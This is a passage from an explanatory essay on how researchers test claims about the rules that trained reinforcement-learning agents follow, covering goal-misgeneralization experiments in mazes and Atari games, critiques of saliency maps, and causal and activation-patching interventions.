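The coin and cheese experiments tested whether an agent pursued an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent followed colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so it could not succeed by learning to go to a fixed location. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This suggests that the agent had learned to go to the yellow object.

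Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two objects in this experiment differed in more than colour and shape. The agent sees a shrunken version of the game picture. Shrinking made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so an agent might have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view. The gem's yellow also differed slightly from the line's.

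Ramanauskas and Şimşek redesigned the objects so that both stayed visible, used pure colours and built small mazes in which neither object could block the way to the other. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent in 1,000 mazes. When one object was invisible, an agent heading for the other still stepped on the invisible one first about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

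Most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. The rule "go to the yellow thing" is wrong for the agents that chose the green line, even though it correctly predicted their choices when the line was red.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to how a computer stores colours. The agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and training doesn't favour any of these. On a black background, agents that rely on a single grid would see the following:

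| Objects in the maze | Visible in the red grid | Visible in the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line, green line | Red line only | Green line only |

Under this hypothesis, agents that prefer a green line to a red one probably use the green grid, so they should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, but also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. The table shows another problem with the hypothesis. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so relying on that grid can't explain why an agent would prefer the line. Agents may also be somewhat sensitive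 to shape.

The random seed affected how agents behaved on changed levels, even when every agent learned its task. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A prediction about agents trained this way could be wrong about that one even if it were right about all the others. A claim about which algorithm an agent follows therefore has to specify the trained network it covers or give a probability across networks.

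### Too many keys and too many shields

An agent can also overvalue something that is useful only as a means. In the Keys and Chests game, which Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, then tested it in levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, whereas an agent trying only to open as many chests as possible would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the top-right corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

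Langosco and colleagues describe the learned rule as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This rule doesn't specify how often the agent should visit a chest. An agent that sought chests but could not keep count of its keys might also collect too many. The attempts to reach the key pictures are evidence against this alternative, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

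Shah and colleagues produced a similar result by making episodes longer. Their agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collected and losing one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When tested on 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

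The agents trained on short episodes collected a mixture of apples and shields after the monsters had gone, so neither "always prefer shields" nor "prefer shields while there are monsters" describes them. Shah and colleagues place their behaviour in the middle of a spectrum between the two rules. But if we can choose the point on the spectrum after watching the agent, some point will fit almost any mixture. To test the description, we could estimate the mixture in one kind of level and use it to predict what the agent collects in another.

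### Training that changes the rule

Small changes in training can make an attribution wrong. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and a higher percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find it wherever it was. The claim that CoinRun agents move right is therefore about agents that trained with the coin in one place, not about the game or the training method in general.

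The percentage of unusual levels an agent needs in training to learn the intended rule instead of a proxy depends on the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that distinguish the two rules from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In a grid maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, agents given ordinary training followed the corner rule unless about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for about 1 per cent of levels to have the cheese off the dish. Their version of Keys and Chests required about 10 per cent.

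They also tested a way to make better use of rare levels. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible expected score minus the policy's expected score. A policy that always sends the mouse to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. If a second program picks training levels with high regret, the mouse will keep training on levels where going to the corner fails.

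In theory, this guarantees the intended behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy can do as well as possible in every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, regret is at most ε in every level, including those where the corner rule fails. This holds only for levels that the second program can choose, and only if it finds the worst ones.

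In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent of distinguishing levels, where ordinary training had failed. The most advanced method, which also edits levels to make new ones, worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, provided it was given the best possible score for each level. That score is usually unknown, so the program has to estimate it from the agent's best result so far. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely did well by luck in the levels with few chests, which made the estimates unreliable, and the level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

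Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested trained agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. More advanced training increased the number of positions from which the agents could get the cheese. Some agents succeeded when it was in one part of the maze and failed when it was elsewhere. Saying that those agents go to the cheese, or that they go to the corner, would be misleading without saying where the cheese must be for the rule to hold.

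Armstrong and colleagues changed the rule without giving any reward in the new levels. Their method, ACE, collected images from 50 levels with misplaced coins, compared them with the training levels, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then identified the correct reward by choosing between two images. After more training with that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels, up from 59.13. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued the average of both rewards collected it in 65.42 per cent. ACE is proprietary, which makes it harder for others to work out why it succeeds.

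### Predicting choices from an agent's training

Most of these experiments identify a rule after seeing what an agent does in changed levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. They tested each agent on every possible pair of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

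They first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object. If objects A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

This rules out many patterns of choice. If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, although training never required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

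Next they built a simple model of how training produces the scores. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an object's score is the sum of a number for its colour and a number for its shape, all starting at zero. Training raises the target object's score to 4, dividing the increase equally between colour and shape. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" each have 2. If we then train the agent on a red diamond, that object already scores 2 because it is red, so "red" and "diamond" gain only 1 each. "Red" now has 3, "cross" still has 2 and "diamond" has 1.

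If the agent had trained only on the red diamond, it would have given "diamond" a score of 2. The earlier training therefore reduces how much it learns about the new shape, while the old shape keeps its score. In this version, a red cross ends up with 5 and a red diamond with 4, so the agent would choose the cross about 73 per cent of the time even though it trained on the diamond last. Brown and Young also observed in their agents that scores from the first stage persisted, that shared features became stronger and suppressed new ones, and that reversing the order of two related targets could change the final preferences considerably. In their full model, the agent can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the score of another.

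The model has 57 adjustable numbers shared by all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. It did better than random guessing and a version that used only the latest stage. However, a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order explains a fairly small part of the differences between agents.

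The held-out pairs were new to the agents' training, but they were the same kind of test as the pairs the scores came from. Predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is closer to what the prediction criterion requires, because the model was applied to a kind of training that had played no part in fitting it. Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original result with the yellow gem. However, they trained each agent from only one random seed, and in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, changing only the seed could reverse a preference.

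### Which claims earned credit

The table sorts the main attributions by how they were tested. "Fitted afterwards" means the results that suggested a rule are also the main evidence for it.

| Attributed rule | Most relevant test | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay memorised moves | New levels from the same generator | Refuted for agents with enough training levels |
| Go to the coin, or to the cheese | Moving the object | Refuted for agents that trained with it in one place |
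| Move to the end wall | Permeable wall | Refuted |
| Move right | Permeable wall | Earned credit, but not over a baseline of usual actions |
| Ignore the coin completely | Invisible coin | Disputed |
| Go to the top-right corner | Cheese elsewhere in the maze | Mostly fitted afterwards |
| Go to the yellow thing | Green line against yellow gem | Refuted for many agents |
| Find the object through one colour grid | Comparing preferences across tests | Earned partial credit |
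| Collect as many keys as possible | More keys than chests | Mostly fitted afterwards |
| Choose objects by their scores | Held-out pairs, then two-stage agents | Earned credit within these mazes |

A rule that researchers fitted afterwards may still be correct. The corner rule has some additional support from the agents that kept using the corner when the cheese was no longer always there, but those agents were trained differently from the original mouse. To distinguish "go to the top-right corner" from "keep going up and to the right" in the original mouse, researchers could use a maze where the only route to the corner first leads down and to the left.

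## How should a game be changed to test a claimed rule?

Moving the coin tested "go to the coin" well because the rule implied where the agent should go next, and little else in the level had changed. Other changes are harder to interpret, and researchers have made many claims about game-playing agents without changing the game at all. They often base these claims on saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the game picture to mark the pixels that most affect the network's output. A highlighted area around an enemy is not enough evidence that the agent has learned to spot enemies and avoid them.

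In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims were explanations of an agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. In one of these experiments, researchers put an extra pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent repeated its old moves and left the pellet uneaten, as we would expect if it had memorised the route.

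Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. One was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. We can count how often the agent shoots divers, but it is unclear what result would show that it had not misunderstood them. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in every such claim which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned to detect, and what behaviour should result.

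### Three kinds of change

To make a saliency map, a program blurs or masks part of the picture and measures how much the network's output changes. This is already an intervention, but the game would never display a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may be poor evidence of how it plays normally. Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by what each one alters. The game state consists of the variables the game program tracks, such as the ball's position. The semantic concepts are the features the claim is about, such as a gap in a wall.

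| Kind of intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Teleporting the player's character |

An agent may fail after a distortion only because its network can't process images of that sort. A fat-hand intervention unintentionally changes something else that matters, so we can't tell which change caused the result. Semantics-preserving changes are easier to interpret because the claimed rule implies that the agent will either behave as before or mirror its earlier behaviour.

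The category a change falls into depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring a whole maze changes nothing relevant to "go to the cheese", but it does change something relevant to "go to the top-right corner", because the cheese is no longer in that corner. Moving the coin in CoinRun also changes a relevant concept, but deliberately. It would be fat-handed only if it also changed something else, such as how dangerous the route was.

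### Mirrored bricks and false scores

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Once there is a tunnel through the wall, the ball can get behind it and knock out many bricks without the player's help. A popular explanation is that trained agents learn to aim at tunnels, and saliency maps seem to support this because they often highlight the tunnel.

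Atrey and colleagues tested this with a version of the game that lets experimenters set any variable in the game state. When they mirrored the bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the saliency pattern did not follow it. The pattern also did not persist when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient after a shift to the left and more salient after a shift to the right. The saliency apparently depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, which should not happen if the agent has a general ability to detect tunnels.

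This removes the main evidence for the claim, but it doesn't directly test whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at a mirrored tunnel even if the saliency map was dim there. We could test the behaviour by putting tunnels in various places and comparing how often the ball goes in with how often it would go in if the agent were only trying to keep the ball in play.

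Their second case came from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have memorised a route and learned to use the score to identify the next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they froze it, reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000.

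The changes to the score display affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early. Its play therefore depended on the display, which an agent that only covered the grid and avoided enemies would have ignored. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. With one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change in points earned and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for the four alterations. A reader of the map could not have told which alterations did the most harm.

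The results don't establish the bookmark rule either. Atrey and colleagues single out the two irregular changes, the resets and the random numbers, as degrading performance. If the agent used the score to track its place in the game, freezing the score should have been just as disruptive. Perhaps sudden jumps in the digits disturbed the network.

In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby threats. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, they found almost no correlation between distance and saliency (between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies).

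### Is the changed game just harder?

An agent may also fail in a changed game because the game is harder. Even a good driver who steers by the road does worse on ice. A lower score counts against a claimed rule only if we have some reason to think that an agent following the rule would have kept its score.

One check is to train new agents on the changed game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) created variations of Atari games by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. They trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on either the original game or the variation. The table gives the average scores for four of the games.

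| Variation | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variation | Trained and tested on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, agents of the same kind could learn to play the variation about as well as the original game, so the variation was not too hard. But in Kangaroo, even the agents trained without enemies scored nothing. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching enemy monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Removing the monkeys makes it safer to reach the joey but also takes away a source of points, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents never found the reward for reaching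 the joey. The zero scored by agents trained on the original game is therefore poor evidence about whether they had learned to head for the joey.

This control shows that an agent can learn the variation, but not that someone who had mastered the original could play it without more practice. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore used people as a second control and chose variations meant to be easier than the originals. They recruited 160 people online and kept the data of 128. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and its single variation for another 15.

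People improved in 13 of the games, and improved a lot in 11 of those. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents did much worse in most games. The next table shows typical scores before and after the change for people and three kinds of agent. DQN agents learn to estimate the value of each possible action, while PPO agents adjust their choice of actions more directly. IMPALA is another training method, used here with a more complex network.

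| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
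| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Perhaps the most striking case is Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars were stopped, people scored twice as much, but the DQN agent no longer got across at all. IMPALA coped with this change, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents generally lost more. Some agents received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the picture and chose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. They lost less than 30 per cent of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

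Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so these results can't be used to estimate how often agents fail when a game gets easier. Other variations had little effect or helped. In StarGunner, a shooting game, the DQN agent's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood still. IMPALA's average score over all the tested games and variations was still above the level of professional human players.

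The human control also has weaknesses. People always played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They also read a description of the game's objective beforehand, while the agents had only rewards to learn from. The example page that Blüml and colleagues reproduce mentions the change. Most of the human players were beginners. In Boxing, they scored about −3 in the original and −1 in the variation, no better than pressing buttons at random. A change that doesn't hurt a beginner might still disrupt a skill that only an expert has. The control is most convincing in games such as Freeway and Frostbite, where people had learned to play reasonably well and then improved a great deal.

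Colour changes are also a problem because many of these agents receive a shrunken greyscale picture, in which a red ball that people see clearly might be much fainter. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a similar flaw in the yellow-gem experiment. An agent that can't see the ball may still be following the rule "keep the ball in play" as well as it can.

### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent is programmed to move its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent could learn to position its own paddle using either one. Saliency maps highlight both paddles and the ball, so they don't show whether the agent relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle.

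Delfosse and colleagues report earlier experiments in which agents could no longer return the ball reliably when the opponent was invisible or behaved differently. In the variation shown in both tables, the opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. An agent that relied only on the ball and its own paddle could play exactly as before, and should score at least as well because its opponent would have less time to get into position. We can work this out from the rules of the game without relying on the human control, which is weak here. People scored −15.2 in the original and −12.2 in the variation, not far above the −20.6 from random play.

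The PPO agent's advantage over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85 per cent, while IMPALA's fell by only 10 per cent. The claim that agents follow the opponent's paddle in Pong may therefore be right for the DQN and PPO agents and wrong for IMPALA. The form of the input also matters, since the score of a PPO agent trained on pictures with the background removed fell only from 18 to 12.

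The low scores show that the DQN and PPO agents do not play by the ball and their own paddle alone, but not which rule they follow instead. The agents might follow the opponent's paddle, combine that cue with the ball and make mistakes when the two conflict, or play badly whenever the screen looks unfamiliar. Hiding or freezing the opponent could lower the score in all three cases, because the score only adds up the results of hundreds of movements.

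Recording the agent's movements would be more informative. We could hold the opponent's paddle near the top of the screen while the ball heads for the bottom. An agent that follows the opponent should go to the top, one that combines the cues might stop in between, and one that is confused should show no consistent pattern.

Comparing several changes to one game can also narrow down the possible explanations. The PPO agent that scored 391 in Breakout scored 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. So its play doesn't depend much on the colour of the bricks, and not every colour change disrupts it. These scores don't show whether the agent identifies the ball by its colour or just can't see it well enough after the change.

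### Choosing between two rules

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, designed experiments that compare named hypotheses and record what the agent chooses. They used small grid worlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a corridor leads to a junction with a reward pill at either the left or the right end. The floor is grass or sand, and some agents were trained with each floor type always paired with the same side. Such an agent might follow the pill or the floor, and would succeed either way.

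Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor matched the pill's side, while agent B trained with all four combinations. Both went to the pill more than 98 per cent of the time in mazes where the floor matched. The researchers then changed either the pill's position or the floor, but not both.

| Situation | Agent A goes left | Agent B goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, floor matching | 99.6% | 99.6% |
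| Experimenter puts the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Experimenter lays the floor that went with the left | 99.6% | 51.5% |

A short calculation explains the figures near 50 per cent. If we only observe ordinary mazes, the probability of going left when the pill is on the left is

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f | pill left),

where the sum runs over the two types of floor. In ordinary mazes, only one type occurs with the pill on the left, so an agent that follows the floor always goes left. If the experimenter places the pill, its position no longer depends on the floor, and the formula becomes

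P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f).

The word "do" means that someone set the pill's position instead of observing it. Each floor now has a probability of one half. An agent that follows the floor goes left on one type and right on the other, so the result is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Agent A came close to this, while agent B followed the pill regardless of the floor.

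If we score the two rules with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the twenty-maze example, a single turn in a maze where they conflict favours one rule by log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits. Ten turns that all favour the same rule add up to about 32 bits.

Another experiment tested whether an agent remembered a cue or used its surroundings as a reminder. The floor at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end, where the agent could no longer see the cue. One agent had internal memory, while the other had none but could walk along the left or right wall after seeing the cue and later turn towards the nearer wall. Both reached the correct end at least 97 per cent of the time. Déletang and colleagues then pushed both agents to the opposite wall partway along the corridor.

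The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6 per cent of the time. The other agent did so only 10.7 per cent of the time with one cue and 0.4 per cent with the second. It nearly always went to the wrong end, as the nearest-wall rule predicts, whereas we might have expected it to be right about half the time if the push had confused it. Pushing an agent resembles teleporting it, the standard example of a fat-hand intervention, but the push didn't make the task impossible, because the agent with memory still succeeded.

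Two agents can also follow different rules and succeed equally often, so comparing only their rewards can miss the difference. In a third grid world, the reward was behind a door that was sometimes closed and could be opened with a key. One agent had trained with both open and closed doors, and the other only with closed ones. Both got the reward at least 97 per cent of the time, and both nearly always took the key when the door was closed. When the door was open, the first agent took the key 51 per cent of the time and the second 99.6 per cent.

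A single intervention may provide only modest evidence if the agents behave partly at random. Déletang and colleagues put a red and a blue agent in a corridor, where one chose a direction at random and the other copied it about 90 per cent of the time, in the same step. Watching them could not show which was the leader. The researchers then forced the red agent to go left. If blue leads, it goes left half the time, and if red leads, blue goes left about 90 per cent of the time. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, the probability that blue is the leader falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, when blue goes left, and rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, when it goes right. It would take several trials to be confident.

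These examples are easier than most real cases because the researchers chose the agents' training and had a good idea of which rules to compare. Déletang and colleagues say it can be much easier to discover that an agent doesn't follow the pill than that it follows the floor. The floor is an obvious candidate in a simple grid world, but a game like Ms. Pac-Man has many more features that an agent might follow.

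### Nudging the agent's actions

If nobody has a good hypothesis, small random changes may help suggest one. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, added a small random shift to each action after the policy had chosen it and recorded the total reward. They then fitted a two-variable causal summary, in which a single number calculated from the episode's states and actions is supposed to explain differences in total reward.

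The fitting procedure searches for a summary that responds to the shifts in nearly the same way as the full system, which is an approximate version of the condition for causal abstraction. To keep the summary readable, Kekić and colleagues compute the explanatory number by adding separate contributions from each feature at each moment. This can show, for example, that a certain joint angle halfway through an episode tends to go with a high reward.

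They applied the method to policies that swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The summary of one policy suggested that it did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, and the average rewards confirmed this. The task is the same in both directions, so a policy that treated them alike would have done equally well in both. For a second policy, the summary suggested that turning the motor more in the negative direction near the end would help. The pendulum's movements fitted this. It often tipped over in the positive direction after reaching the top, and the policy then drove it through a full rotation to recover.

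Kekić and colleagues also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The summary linked lower rewards to balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. Of 400 missed balls they examined, more had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than on the inner side.

These summaries identify when a policy succeeds or fails, but not the rule it follows. Many rules could produce a pendulum policy that works better clockwise. The policy might push more weakly on one side, or push equally hard but at the wrong moment. To find out which, we could start the pendulum in pairs of mirror-image positions and compare the motor commands. If the policy pushes more weakly on one side, the commands should differ in size from the start. If its timing is wrong, they should be similar in size but come earlier or later in the swing.

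## What do interventions inside the network add?

Some algorithms lead to the same moves in almost every level of a game, so changing the level rarely shows which one an agent follows. An agent that pushes boxes around a warehouse might plan a route for each box in advance. Or it might have learned so many separate responses that it makes the same moves as a planner without representing a route. We can try to tell these apart by changing the agent's internal representation of the route while leaving the warehouse as it is. A planner should follow the new route, whereas the other agent has no such representation to change.

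The most common method is activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run with those from a run on another input. If those activations encode the position of the cheese, the network should act as though the cheese were where it was in the other run.

Resampling is patching from a randomly chosen input. Suppose someone claims that a group of activations carries the cheese's position and nothing else. We pick a random maze with the cheese in the same place and patch in that group's activations. If the claim is right, the network will behave as before, even if the walls are completely different. If we pick a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network should act on the new position. We should compare behaviour maze by maze, because a swap that improves play in some mazes and worsens it in others can leave the average score the same.

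In a direct edit, researchers set part of the network to a value they choose, which need not come from any run. Ablation, which removes a part or sets it to zero, can show that the part matters but not what information it carries.

Researchers often decide what to edit by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads some fact from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

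### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* applies these methods to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The researchers first tried to predict which it would do, using 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split.

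The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A formula fitted to three features of the maze was right in 82.4 per cent of mazes held back from the fitting. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

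The formula removes just over a third of the baseline's errors, which is good evidence that the agent's choice depends on the layout and isn't random. It is weaker evidence for any particular rule. The researchers chose the three features from eleven after seeing which predicted well, although they got similar results on another 10,000 mazes. They suggest that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the agent, because straight-line distance seemed to matter even when the number of steps was the same. But without the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, the formula's accuracy falls only to 81.7 per cent. This feature also had no weight in three of thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, and the opposite effect in one.

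The researchers then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. They looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that became active near the cheese wherever it was. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

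The difference between these figures supports the claim that the channels influence the choice through the cheese's position. The 11 per cent counts against the stronger claim that they carry no other information, since the figure should then be zero. The 40 per cent is harder to judge without knowing how often the agent's turn changes when the real cheese is moved to those positions. It would not always change, because both positions may lie down the same passage or the agent may be heading for the corner anyway. The count also includes every change of move, whether or not the new position implied that change.

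Another measurement gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square, including the many where the cheese's position makes little difference. As a control, they also resampled 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
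| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70 per cent of the disturbance remained when the position was the same, which is a lot if these channels mainly carry position. The researchers acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis would suggest, and think they may have picked channels that strongly affect the agent's moves in general.

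### Moving the agent with one number

If the rest of the network uses the channels to locate the cheese, editing them to represent a false position should redirect the agent. The researchers set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in a single channel, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. Sometimes it did not go there, much as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

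To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and recorded the probability of each move along the shortest path there. Their score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which makes paths of different lengths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. An agent that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 2.6 per cent of the time.

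Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The researchers infer that the network has other pathways for the cheese's position, which they have not found. That is plausible, but real cheese produces a pattern of activity across many squares and channels, while their edit changed just one activation in each channel, so some of the shortfall may come from how crude the edit was. Patching all eleven channels with their activations from a run with cheese on the target square would give those channels a realistic pattern, and any remaining shortfall would be better evidence of other pathways.

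They also added and subtracted whole patterns of activity. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. These results fit better if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place, because adding a signal that is already there would change nothing. If it represented how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, adding it should have made the attraction stronger. Consistent with this, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. However, in a few mazes, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese.

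### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a type of network called a DRC on this game. It had no simulator for trying out moves, but it rivalled agents that did. It also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. The network runs its three layers three times for each move and keeps a memory between moves.

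Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that uses complicated rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore looked for planning inside a DRC. They require a planner to form sequences of future actions, to evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and to act on them.

They trained probes to predict, from the network's activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and sometimes a longer route replaced a blocked one. The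 arrows became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five moves.

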